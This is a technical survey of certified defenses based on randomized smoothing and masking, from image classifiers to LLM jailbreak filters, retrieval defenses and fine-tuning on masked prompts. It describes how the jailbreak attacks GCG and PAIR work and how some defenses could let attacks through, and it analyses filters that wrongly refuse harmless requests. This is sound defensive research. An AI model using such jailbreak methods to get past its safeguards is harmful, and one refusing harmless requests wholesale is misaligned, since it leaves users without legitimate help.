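Masking makes it easier to test the effect of the network's design, because two models can classify copies of an image with exactly the same pixels visible. The scattered pixels that Levine and Feizi used for handwritten digits show little of the detail in a photograph. To defend against stickers and other changes confined to one area, they later used copies that show only one vertical strip of the image.

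Salman and colleagues used strips 19 pixels wide on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each copy of a photograph shows one strip and hides the rest, which is more than 91% of the picture. There are 224 strips, counting those that wrap around the edge, so the system classifies all of them and the certificate holds with certainty. A square sticker of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. Each of these could switch its vote from the leading class to its rival, which narrows the lead by two, so the sticker cannot change the answer if the lead is more than 100 votes.

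With a perfect classifier, the strips could be up to 80 pixels wide, or 36% of the image. If the attacker could change the same number of pixels anywhere in the image, random masking could leave at most 33 of the 50,176 pixels visible. Each copy can show hundreds of times as many because the guarantee covers only changes inside one square.

The experiment compares two families of networks. A convolutional network such as a ResNet combines neighbouring pixels and builds up a view of the whole picture over many layers, so it has to process the blank area too. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a token. Every token can exchange information with every other from the first layer, and the program can simply leave out tokens for squares that are completely hidden. Both kinds were fine-tuned on strips and then voted on the same strips:

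| Network | Parameters (millions) | Undefended accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy with strips (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (transformer) | 5 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 69.8 | 50.6 | 19.1 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 22 | 79.7 | 63.5 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 24.7 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 86 | 81.7 | 69.3 | 12.4 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 17.5 |

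The two larger transformers lose less accuracy than convolutional networks of similar size, by 8.4 and 5.1 points. The smallest transformer loses slightly more than its counterpart, though it has fewer than half as many parameters. On CIFAR-10, with strips 4 pixels wide on images 32 pixels wide, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 90.8% and the wide ResNet's from 97.9% to 88.2%. Only the losses for this largest pair are reliable, because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks got which score.

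Accuracy barely changed when Salman and colleagues ran the transformers with the hidden squares included as blanks, so the ability to leave those squares out doesn't explain the transformers' higher accuracy. Leaving them out mainly saves time. That saving and the model's lower computing requirements let the smoothed ViT-S process 1,024 images in 14 seconds, while the smoothed ResNet-50 took 150. The higher accuracy may come from the way attention connects distant parts of an image. It may also come from earlier training, since the transformers and the ResNets started from publicly released networks that different groups had trained in different ways.

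A ResNet's accuracy also depends on how it is trained on strips. Levine and Feizi's ResNet reached 44.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet, seven points below the ResNet-50 in the table. Salman and colleagues found that ResNets overfit the strips badly unless training stops early, but they also started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so early stopping may not explain the whole gain.

Strips of 19 pixels put the ResNet at a further disadvantage. Salman and colleagues took the networks trained at that width and widened the strips only for the vote:

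| Network | Strip width | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Certified against a 2% sticker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5 | 24.7 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 37 | 57.8 | 18.3 | 19.0 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5 | 16.2 | 31.6 |
| ViT-S | 37 | 67.1 | 12.6 | 30.7 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3 | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2 | 8.5 | 38.2 |

A wider strip lets the sticker touch more copies, which raises the required lead from 100 votes to 136. The networks also recognise more of the copies correctly, and the two effects on certified accuracy nearly cancel. Several points of the original accuracy loss therefore added no robustness. The difference in loss between ResNet-50 and ViT-S narrows from 8.4 to 5.7 points. When Salman and colleagues also trained the ResNet on strips 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, within six points of the transformer's. But on CIFAR-10, certified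 accuracy dropped steeply when strips were wider than 4 pixels.

Salman and colleagues point out that their best model's accuracy on ordinary images, 73.2%, is only three points below that of an undefended ResNet-50. It is 8.5 points below that of the same transformer without the defense. Using only every tenth strip lowers accuracy by another 0.6 points and makes the system ten times faster.

### Certified methods that do not add noise

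Certified defenses that don't use smoothing might also lose accuracy. To find out how much of the loss is specific to smoothing, one would compare smoothing with another certified method on the same data, against the same input changes, and with networks of similar strength.

Stickers allow a partial comparison. Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard are certified defenses that limit how much of the image each internal feature of the network can depend on. For stickers covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, the results in Salman and colleagues' comparison are:

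| Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 |
| PatchGuard, tuned for this sticker size | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Strips of 19 pixels, ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 18.3 |
| Strips of 19 pixels, ViT-S | 63.5 | 31.6 |

All four defenses restrict the evidence any one part of the system can use and fall well short of ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so the loss is clearly not unique to voting over masked copies. The comparison doesn't include undefended versions of the networks behind the first two, so we can't tell which method loses the least accuracy. PatchGuard's guarantee is also narrower because it certifies nothing against stickers larger than the size it was tuned for.

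For small changes spread over the whole image, the main alternative to smoothing is deterministic certified training. This method calculates outer limits on how far any permitted change could move the network's outputs, and trains the network so that the correct class still scores highest at those limits. The certificate holds with certainty, and classifying an image takes one run of the network. However, the limits are often loose in a large network, so training has to simplify the network until they are tight enough. Cohen and colleagues quote Wong and colleagues, who developed one such method in 2018, as acknowledging that many of the weights in their networks end up at exactly zero.

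Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three of these networks on CIFAR-10, using ℓ2 changes. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii when it used the same small residual network, and at every radius when it used a larger one. The second result suggests that smoothing has a practical advantage because it can use networks too large for the deterministic method. A defender might lose more accuracy relative to the undefended network and still end up with a more accurate system.

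The first result is limited evidence about the loss of clean accuracy. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, Wong and colleagues had trained their three networks for radii of about 0.035, 0.14 and 0.56, while the smoothed network used a single noise level of about 0.13. (The paper gives larger numbers because this experiment rescaled the images first.) A deterministic network trained for a radius of 0.035 could be ahead at the smallest radii merely because it was trained for so little protection. A fair comparison of clean accuracy would use the same network for both methods and tune both for the same target radius.

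The other two comparisons are less even because the smoothed network was larger in both. Smoothing certified more photographs of house numbers than a method that limits how quickly a network's output can change, and more CIFAR-10 images than a method for ordinary networks. In 2019, no other certified defense had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet, so there was no comparison at that scale.

Results for ℓ∞ changes, which Wong and colleagues' method mainly addresses, don't allow a fair comparison either. To cover every change of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian smoothing has to certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At a radius of only 1.5, Cohen and colleagues' best network certified 14% of images, with a clean accuracy of 47%. Much of that poor result comes from using an ℓ2 certificate to guarantee ℓ∞ robustness, because the certificate also covers many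 changes that an ℓ∞ attacker could not make. For 2 steps, the required radius is 0.43, and the network at σ = 0.25 certified at least 42% of images, with a clean accuracy of 77%. A deterministic method trained directly for ℓ∞ doesn't have to cover the additional changes, so a difference in clean accuracy between the two methods would not measure how much accuracy is lost by adding noise.

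## Experiments on text and language-model tasks

For text, the masking certificate requires hiding more than half of the words before it covers even one changed word. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how well a classifier can work from the remaining words. Zeng and colleagues measured this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which they fine-tuned on masked text before smoothing it. They used AG News, a set of short news items in four topics, and SST2, a set of sentences that are either positive or negative. Without the defense, RoBERTa averaged 94.3% accuracy on both data sets over three test runs.

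| Words masked | News topics: clean accuracy (%) | News topics: certified words | Sentiment: clean accuracy (%) | Sentiment: certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 1 | 89.3 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | not reported | not reported |

The certified numbers are the published medians, which are probably one word too high because of the likely error in the printed algorithm. With 80% of the words hidden, the classifier loses about 2 points of accuracy on topics and 13 on sentiment. With up to 60% hidden, its accuracy on topics is slightly higher than the undefended figure. The two figures seem to come from different random samples of 1,000 items, so part of this gain may be chance, though training on masked text may also have helped.

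### Why topics survive heavier masking

AG News and SST2 differ in both task and text length, and length explains only part of the gap in accuracy loss. AG News items average 43 words and SST2 texts about 19, so the same masking rate leaves fewer words of an SST2 text. But when masking leaves about four words in each, by hiding 90% of a news item or 80% of an SST2 text, the loss is 3 points on AG News and 13 on SST2.

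Zeng and colleagues attribute the rest to how the evidence is spread across the words in each task. A news item usually contains several words that reveal its topic, and longer items contain more of them, whereas the sentiment of a sentence often depends on one or two words, however long the sentence is.

Very short news items are also hard to classify under heavy masking. At 90% masking, each copy of an 11- to 20-word item shows only one or two words. The smoothed classifier got 80% of these items right, compared with 93% for the undefended one. For longer items, the loss was between one and five percentage points.

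At the same masking rate, accuracy on sentiment falls to 49.6%, which is no better than guessing between two classes. Zeng and colleagues report that they could not train a usable classifier at this rate, and they attribute this to the hidden sentiment words. However, the copies may still have contained useful information. For example, a classifier might recognise every sentiment word it sees but answer "positive" whenever it sees none. Most copies of every text would then be classified as "positive", and the smoothed classifier would be right about half of the time.

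### Low average losses without a certificate

Zeng and colleagues also report an average loss of 2.07 points in clean accuracy over three data sets. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on news at 90% masking and by 3.6 points on SST2 at 30%, but rose by 1.5 points at 30% on IMDB, a set of much longer film reviews. Masking 30% of the words can't certify a text against even one changed word, so the average is a poor measure of how much clean accuracy is lost to obtain a certificate.

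The gain on IMDB may also be due to chance. Every accuracy figure in the IMDB results is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 reviews, although the paper gives the number as 1,000. If the test did use 200, a gain of 1.5 points amounts to three reviews.

On SST2, masking 30% of words at random lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The 3.6-point loss came from a version that is more likely to mask words to which a language model assigns low probability, because an attacker's replacements tend to be improbable. In an untampered sentence, improbable words probably carry much of the information, which would explain the larger loss.

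Some tasks lose accuracy even when most of the text is visible. Natural language inference asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the SNLI benchmark for this task, masking only 15% of the words lowered accuracy from 91.0% to an average of 87.6%. In classifying news by topic, the classifier lost about as much accuracy only when 90% of the words were masked. The way the masked copies are combined may also matter. Averaging their class scores instead of counting votes reduced the loss on SNLI from 3.4 to 1.4 points, but this difference is uncertain because the three voting runs ranged from 86.2% to 89.5%.

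### Synonyms and deletions

Noise can be much less harmful if it preserves the meaning of the text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words with synonyms and certifies that no substitution of listed synonyms can change the answer. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on news topics, SAFER showed no measurable loss of accuracy, averaging 95.0% against 94.1% for undefended BERT. BERT with 90% of the words masked averaged 91.1%.

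Predictions were also much less uncertain with synonym substitution than with masking. Zeng and colleagues measured the average entropy of the predicted class distributions, which is zero when all of the probability is on one class. It was 0.006 for SAFER, which substitutes synonyms, and 0.587 for masking at a 90% rate.

SAFER's disadvantage is its narrower guarantee. The defender has to know which synonyms an attacker might use, and the certificate doesn't cover misspellings or words missing from the synonym list. But SAFER can give a different answer when someone replaces "love" with "hate".

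*RS-Del* (2023) instead widens the guarantee to cover insertions and removals by deleting parts of the input at random. Huang and colleagues adapted it to language in *CERT-ED*, where deletion had higher clean accuracy than masking on long texts but lower clean accuracy on short ones.

### Prompts with altered characters

A defended language model has to write a useful reply, not just choose a label as a classifier does. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful text it would normally refuse to write. The system makes several copies of the prompt and alters a small percentage of the characters in each. The model replies to every copy, and an automatic judge classifies each reply as harmful or harmless. The system then returns a random reply from the larger group, so even a user with a harmless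 request gets an answer to an altered prompt.

The experiments used two models from 2023, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Vicuna with 13 billion. PIQA asks which of two methods achieves a practical goal, and OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions with four options. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten copies per question. "Scattered" means the altered characters are in random places, and "block" means they are adjacent.

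| Model and test | Guessing | Undefended | 2% scattered | 2% block | 5% scattered | 5% block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PIQA | 50 | 76.7 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| Vicuna, PIQA | 50 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Llama 2, OpenBookQA | 25 | 33.8 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 26.8 |
| Vicuna, OpenBookQA | 25 | 33.1 | 30.2 | 31.4 | 23.2 | 25.4 |

Altering 5% of the characters in random places lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA by 14.6 points, more than half of its advantage over guessing. Altering a contiguous block of characters does less damage because it affects fewer words. Eight scattered changes in a 168-character prompt can damage eight words, while a block of eight characters damages only two or three.

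On OpenBookQA, altering 5% of the characters removed almost all of the undefended models' advantage over guessing. That advantage was less than nine points, so the differences are small in points, and Robey and colleagues describe the results as particularly close to those of the undefended models. A third benchmark, ToxiGen, tests whether a model can tell if a statement is toxic. The undefended models scored only 51.6% and 52.9% on it, so it could hardly reveal any damage.

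Accuracy on PIQA also rose with the number of copies. For Llama 2 with 5% scattered changes, it rose from 55.1% with two copies to 64.3% with twenty. This is odd because the defense votes only on whether the replies are harmful, then returns one of them at random. A possible explanation is that the evaluation took a vote on the answer options instead. If so, the defense as described would give less accurate answers than the table shows.

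The defense works well against some attacks at the same strength. With ten copies and 5% of characters altered, it cut the success rate of GCG, which appends a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request, from 58% to 1% on Vicuna. It cut the success rate of PAIR, which writes its attacks in ordinary language, only from 82% to 47%. However, the main robustness figures come from the best of several settings, which altered up to 20% of characters, while the multiple-choice tests altered at most 5%. At 20%, the models often replied that the attacked prompts were a series of unrelated words and symbols.

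On a test of instruction following, performance fell roughly linearly as the share of altered characters rose. Robey and colleagues consider the loss manageable when up to 5% of characters are altered. They also propose a variant that answers the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a harmful reply. This variant matched the undefended model on the same test at every noise level.

As printed, though, the variant can't protect the model. A fragile attack fails on most of the altered copies, so the system would pass the intact attack to the model and return its harmful reply. Yet the paper reports that GCG succeeded at most 2% of the time against this variant. The experiments presumably used a different rule, and we can't tell whether the variant avoids the loss without knowing that rule.

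### Newer models and gentler changes

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, argue that a smoothed model performs only as well as the original model does on altered inputs. This is roughly true of SmoothLLM, which returns a reply to one altered copy, but a model that takes a vote over answers can do better than the original does on altered inputs. For example, if the original model answers 60% of the altered copies of every question correctly, a vote over enough copies is almost always right.

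In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues made changes that a person would hardly notice, such as typing errors and different prompt formats. They tested three newer open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on classification tasks. The changes still lowered accuracy on some tasks but raised it on others. For the main tests, they selected tasks on which the changes had caused a drop of more than 1%, so these results don't show how common such losses are.

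A system can also reword the whole prompt instead of damaging its characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) does this with transformations meant to preserve the meaning. The paper reports a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance than competing defenses, on three models and two instruction-following data sets. As with synonyms, ordinary performance depends heavily on whether the rewording preserves what the user asked for. Changing "at most three" to "a few", for example, is harmless in casual conversation but can change the meaning of an exact instruction.

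### Harmless requests that look harmful

Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), runs a safety filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the prompt passes, the method doesn't change the model's reply. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions with tokens erased from the end is the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter flags that request as harmful.

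Rejecting a prompt when any shortened version of it is flagged causes wrongful refusals. For example, one shortened version of "How do I blow up a photo for printing?" is "How do I blow up", and a single mistaken flag is enough to reject the question. In a majority vote, the other versions could overrule that mistake.

Checking more versions with the same filter can never reduce wrongful refusals. If the filter had a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each version, independently of the others, 21 checks would reject 10% of harmless prompts. The increase should be smaller in practice, because the versions share most of their words and their errors are therefore not independent. The number of checks also depends on where the attacker can insert text. Erasing up to three tokens anywhere in a 20-token prompt produces 1,350 shortened versions.

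Kumar and colleagues confirm that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the maximum number of erased tokens grows, especially when Llama 2 is the filter. Multiple-choice tests would probably miss most of this loss.

### Details that must stay together

Masking a prompt causes a different kind of loss, which a multiple-choice score can also miss. Consider this request of 22 words:

> Write a reply to Ms Okafor that declines the Tuesday meeting and proposes Thursday at three in no more than sixty words.

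A copy with half of the words hidden might read:

> Write \_\_ reply to \_\_ \_\_ that \_\_ the Tuesday meeting \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ at \_\_ \_\_ no \_\_ than \_\_ words.

If each copy of this task shows a random half of the words, a model could still easily pick "a message about a meeting" from four possible descriptions. To write the message, it also needs to know who should receive it, whether to accept or decline, which new time to propose, and how long the message may be. Five words supply most of these details: "Okafor", "declines", "Thursday", "three" and "sixty". Only about one copy in 57 contains all five.

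More copies don't solve this problem. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" each appear in about half of the copies, so the system could find both days by combining copies. It would still have to work out which day to decline and which to propose, and many copies hide the words that make this clear.

Arithmetic and code depend on exact details in the same way. If a problem contains four numbers that all affect the result and half of the words are hidden in each copy, at most one copy in 16 includes all four numbers. A code request may depend on one variable name or on whether a list starts at zero or one. By contrast, a question about a general fact often contains several clues to the same answer, and the answer options add more.

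All the accuracy figures above come from benchmarks, so they don't measure how often users' requests to deployed systems depend on such details.

### Passages answered one at a time

Retrieval-augmented generation systems search for relevant passages, then have a language model answer from them. An attacker may have planted false information in one of the passages. *RobustRAG*, the defense in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), splits the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. If each of ten passages forms its own group, one corrupted passage can affect only one of the ten answers.

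This isolation should reduce accuracy only slightly when several passages each contain the full answer. It reduces accuracy more when the answer depends on facts from different passages. If a user asks which of two scientists was born first, and each birth date appears in a different passage, no isolated answer can draw on both dates. Larger groups of passages are more likely to keep the dates together, but they weaken the protection. With two groups of five, one corrupted passage can affect half the answers.

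Rare facts cause a similar problem. If only one of ten passages contains the answer, the system must accept the reply based on that passage over nine replies that contain no answer. But a system that does this will also accept a reply based on a single corrupted passage.

Combining the replies can cause further errors, because correct replies may be worded differently. The paper's example is a question about the world's highest mountain, to which "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are all valid answers.

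### Text combined with images

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested safety filters on memes whose text and image are each harmless alone but hateful together. One defense keeps a random sample of the text and, independently, a random sample of the image. Whatever share of the input it kept, the smoothed probability of "unsafe" fell below the required threshold, so the defense could not certify any of the memes.

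If a filter scores these memes below its threshold, it lets them through even when nobody has tampered with them. Delattre, Wu and colleagues chose memes that depend on both parts, so the result doesn't show how often the defense would fail on ordinary ones. But it clearly shows that noise can destroy a relationship the classifier needs.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) to the images given to LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about pictures, and left the text prompts unchanged. A second language model classified each free-text reply as harmful or not, so each reply could count as a vote for one of two classes.

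The experiments used harmful requests that the model should refuse, such as asking how to rob a bank. Since the request is in the text and the image can be unrelated to it, a model that can't make out the image can still refuse correctly. A model can therefore do well on these prompts even if it has lost much of its accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs.

For ordinary questions, Seferis and colleagues propose that the second model group replies with the same meaning and the system return one from the largest group. This avoids the problem of different wordings, but it may favour vague replies. If the noise makes a dog's breed hard to recognise, most copies may produce "a dog", which would outvote the few that name the breed correctly.

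## Trials of fine-tuning language models on noisy inputs

Language models lose some accuracy on masked or noised prompts because they were not trained on such prompts. SmoothLLM, for example, changes characters in the prompt but does not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on inputs damaged in the same way should remove this part of the loss, as it did for image classifiers.

### What the training can repair

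The method is the same as for images, except that a random mask can take the place of the noise. Each time a training example x comes up, the program damages it afresh and asks the model for the correct label y. If x̃ is the damaged copy, the training minimises the expected loss

L(θ) = E[−log P_θ(y | x̃)],

where θ stands for the weights. The lowest possible loss belongs to a model that gives each label its true probability in light of what is still visible. An untuned model may be far from this ideal because it finds the damaged text strange, and the training can close that gap.

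Training cannot recover hidden words. Suppose a safety filter receives a copy that shows only "how" and "kill", and 80% of the training requests that could have produced this copy are harmful. The filter's best prediction is an 80% probability of "harmful", which gives the lowest possible average loss on such copies, 0.50. It will then label all of them harmful, including those that come from a question about a frozen computer process. If most copies of that question look like this, the vote will reject it, however long training continues. With mostly harmless training examples, the filter would label the same copy harmless.

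The two main trials use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 64 has about 524,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Even a small correction can change how the model answers ordinary prompts, so a trial should also measure that change.

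### A trial on network traffic

The clearest comparison of models with and without noisy fine-tuning comes from network security. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Zhenpeng Li uses a language model to sort network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of attack. Li adds noise to some of each connection's measurements, such as its port, packet counts and packet sizes, and a program then writes the measurements as a short text for the model. Only the measurements that an attacker can set directly receive noise, which are 14 of 25 in the CIC-IDS-2018 data set. The certificate covers changes only to those 14.

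Li fine-tuned two open models with 8 billion parameters, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using LoRA of rank 16. The noisy training set contained every original example plus two copies with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, all with the correct label. A later run used four noisy copies. The table gives the results of smoothing at the same noise level, with 200 votes per test input. All figures are percentages, and "certified" means certified accuracy at radius 0.05:

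| Data set | Model | Certified, no noisy copies | Certified, 2 copies | Certified, 4 copies | Clean accuracy, 2 copies | Clean accuracy, 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 20.6 | 76 | 61 | 82 | 74 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 68 | 74 | 79 | 79 |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 33.3 | 82 | 88 | 88 | 96 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
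| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3-8B | not reported | 4 | 76 | 36 | 83 |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | not reported | 10 | 69 | 42 | 70 |

On CIC-IDS-2018, fine-tuning on two noisy copies of each example raised LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy from 20.6% to 76%. Some of that gain may come from inputs the smoothed model already answered correctly, but with too few votes to certify. To certify a radius of 0.05, the correct class needs about 69% of the 200 votes, so an input on which it gets 60% counts as a failure even though the smoothed model answers it correctly. On RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B fine-tuned with two noisy copies was right on 36% of inputs but had a certified accuracy of only 4%.

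Li doesn't report the clean accuracy of the smoothed models without noisy tuning, so we can't tell how much clean accuracy the training recovered. It probably recovered a lot for LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021. That data set has three classes with equal numbers of test inputs, and 33.3% is what a model scores if it gives every input the same label.

The remaining loss on CIC-IDS-2018 looks small. Accuracy was about 84% without smoothing or noisy tuning, though Li doesn't say for which of the two models. The smoothed models reached 82% and 79% after tuning with two noisy copies. With only 160 test inputs, the margin of error is about six points, so the loss could be zero or closer to ten points.

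For the other data sets, the best available baseline comes from a companion paper, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026), which tested the same two models without smoothing. It reports macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms and weights all classes equally. On HIKARI-2021 both models scored 0.99, which suggests that LLaMA3-8B lost about 11 points of accuracy after tuning with two noisy copies and about 3 with four. On RT-IoT2022 Qwen3-8B scored 0.88, well above the 70% it reached with smoothing. These comparisons are rough because the training differed. LLaMA3-8B was not fine-tuned in the companion paper, and its scores of 0.45 on CIC-IDS-2018 and 0.63 on RT-IoT2022 are lower than the 74% and 83% it reached with smoothing after tuning with four noisy copies.

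### Noise or simply more training

In the main comparison, adding two noisy copies of each example tripled the training set, and Li kept the number of passes at five. The noisy models may therefore have had three times as many updates as the clean ones, so some of the improvement could come from longer training. A fairer control would train on three clean copies of each example.

Another of Li's experiments comes closer to such a control. The vote used noise on all measurements, including those an attacker can't set. One set of models had trained with noise on only the measurements an attacker can set, and another with noise on all measurements. Both sets trained on one clean and two noisy copies of each example, so the amount of training was the same. When the training noise matched the noise used in the vote, LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy rose from 4% to 57% on CIC-IDS-2018, from 33% to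 99% on HIKARI-2021, and from 5% to 67% on RT-IoT2022. Qwen3-8B's rose from 22% to 64%, from 98% to 99%, and from 9% to 60% on the same datasets.

So training on one kind of noise doesn't prepare a model for another. This is easy to believe for a language model, since a small change in a number can turn it into different tokens. But these figures are again certified accuracies.

### The failure on RT-IoT2022

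With two noisy copies per example, the training failed on RT-IoT2022, a set of traffic from internet-connected devices. The smoothed LLaMA3-8B got 36% right and the smoothed Qwen3-8B got 42%, while always giving the same answer would have scored about 24%. With four noisy copies and the same noise at test time, accuracy rose to 83% and 70%. The noise had therefore left enough evidence in the inputs for better training to recover at least 47 points of LLaMA3-8B's initial loss and 28 points of Qwen3-8B's.

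XGBoost, a much simpler model that combines many decision trees and works on the numbers directly, certified 74% of the RT-IoT2022 inputs under the same noise without being trained on noisy inputs. This supports the reading that the information was still in the measurements and the language models had not yet learned to use it.

Adding noisy copies didn't help on every dataset. On CIC-IDS-2018, going from two copies to four lowered LLaMA3-8B's clean accuracy from 82% to 74% and its certified accuracy from 76% to 61%. Li interprets this as too much regularisation, meaning the noise kept the model from fitting the data closely enough. But he trained each model only once, so an unlucky run could also explain the drop. Bad luck may also have contributed to the failure on RT-IoT2022, although two different models failed there in the same way.

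These results may overstate how well models would handle masked prompts, because the noise left much of every input untouched, whereas a mask may hide any word of a request. On HIKARI-2021, the noise affected 25 of 82 measurements. Qwen3-8B still got every test input right at σ = 1.0, four times the noise it had trained on, so it could probably get the answer from the other 57. On CIC-IDS-2018, the same increase in noise lowered LLaMA3-8B's clean accuracy by only four points.

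The tuned models also worked only on the data set they had been tuned on. LLaMA3-8B, tuned with four noisy copies on either CIC-IDS-2018 or HIKARI-2021, scored 33.3% on the other, which is chance level for the test's three classes. The two data sets record different measurements under different names, so the text differed from the tuning examples even before noise was added. A defense for a general assistant would need training examples from many kinds of request.

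### Tuning a chat model on masked prompts

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, on masked prompts. For each training example, they chose at random how many tokens to leave visible, hid the rest of the user's text, and trained the model to give the correct safety label or a refusal. The same tuned model can therefore be used whatever fraction of the tokens is visible. They trained for three epochs using LoRA of rank 64, batches of 128 examples, and a learning rate that rose to its peak over the first 100 steps.

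The only training data the paper names are four fifths of AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. Three epochs on those 416 prompts, in batches of 128, take about 10 steps, so the training would have ended long before the learning rate reached its peak. Filling 100 steps would have required almost 4,300 examples. Cheng and colleagues must have used other data or several stored copies of each prompt, but the paper doesn't describe them. The choice of data matters for harmless requests, because a model trained only on harmful ones can minimise its loss by refusing everything.

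To measure benign utility, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question that covers 57 subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent at each retained fraction, along with a second score that the paper calls "benign accuracy":

| Tokens visible | MMLU | "Benign accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2 | not reported |
| 20% | 48.6 | not reported |
| 30% | 56.1 | 68.2 |
| 40% | 62.4 | not reported |
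| 50% | 65.8 | 86.5 |
| 60% | 67.2 | not reported |
| 70% | 67.9 | 94.1 |
| 80% | 68.1 | not reported |
| 90% | 68.3 | not reported |
| All, undefended model | not reported | 96.5 |

On MMLU, accuracy is only 2.5 points lower with half of the tokens hidden than with a tenth hidden. Beyond half, it falls increasingly fast. With 90% hidden, accuracy is 9 points above chance, so the model has lost almost four fifths of its advantage over chance.

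The benign accuracy in the second column can't be accuracy on MMLU, as Cheng and colleagues define it, because at a retained fraction of 0.7 they report 94.1% for benign accuracy and 67.9% for MMLU. Nor are the two the same scores on different scales, since between fractions of 0.7 and 0.3 benign accuracy drops by 26 points and MMLU by 12. The claim that the defense keeps 94.1% benign utility, against 96.5% for the undefended model, therefore rests on an unknown test. Cheng and colleagues also call the MMLU result of 67.9% comparable to the baseline, but they give no MMLU score for the undefended model.

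### What the tuning contributed

Cheng and colleagues take the MMLU results as evidence that the fine-tuning works, but they report no run of the same defense without it. The untuned model might have scored just as well on the masked questions, because the training rewards the model for recognising harmful requests from fragments, which has little to do with answering exam questions about chemistry or law. Llama-3-8B may already have coped with half the tokens missing. Alternatively, practice with gaps in the text may help on every task, or the safety training may have made the exam results slightly worse.

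The safety results don't settle the matter, because the correct response to every test prompt was a refusal. With 10% of the tokens visible, the paper reports a median certificate of 28 tokens. Even by its own rule for computing certificates, that median requires at least 95% of the masked copies to end in a refusal for half of the harmful prompts. Each copy of a 40-token prompt shows only four tokens. Four tokens may usually be enough to recognise a harmful request, but a model that refuses nearly any fragment would produce the same result. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the tuned model refuses harmless requests.

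### Checking the certificate

The certificate determines which rows of the MMLU results matter, but the theorem states its condition incorrectly. Let ρ again be the probability that a masked copy shows none of the changed tokens. The paper's proof correctly derives the condition for masking, p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ). The right side equals 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, so the lead they require is too small by exactly 1, or 100 percentage points. This looks like a slip in the algebra, because the paper uses the correct form elsewhere, in an approximation for small retained fractions.

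If 40% of the tokens are visible and the attacker changes one, ρ is 0.6. The correct condition then requires a lead of 80 points, while the printed one requires a lead of more than minus 20 points, which every winner has. The printed condition would certify a vote of 51% to 49%, although the changed token appears in 40% of the copies and the attack could turn the result into 11% to 89%.

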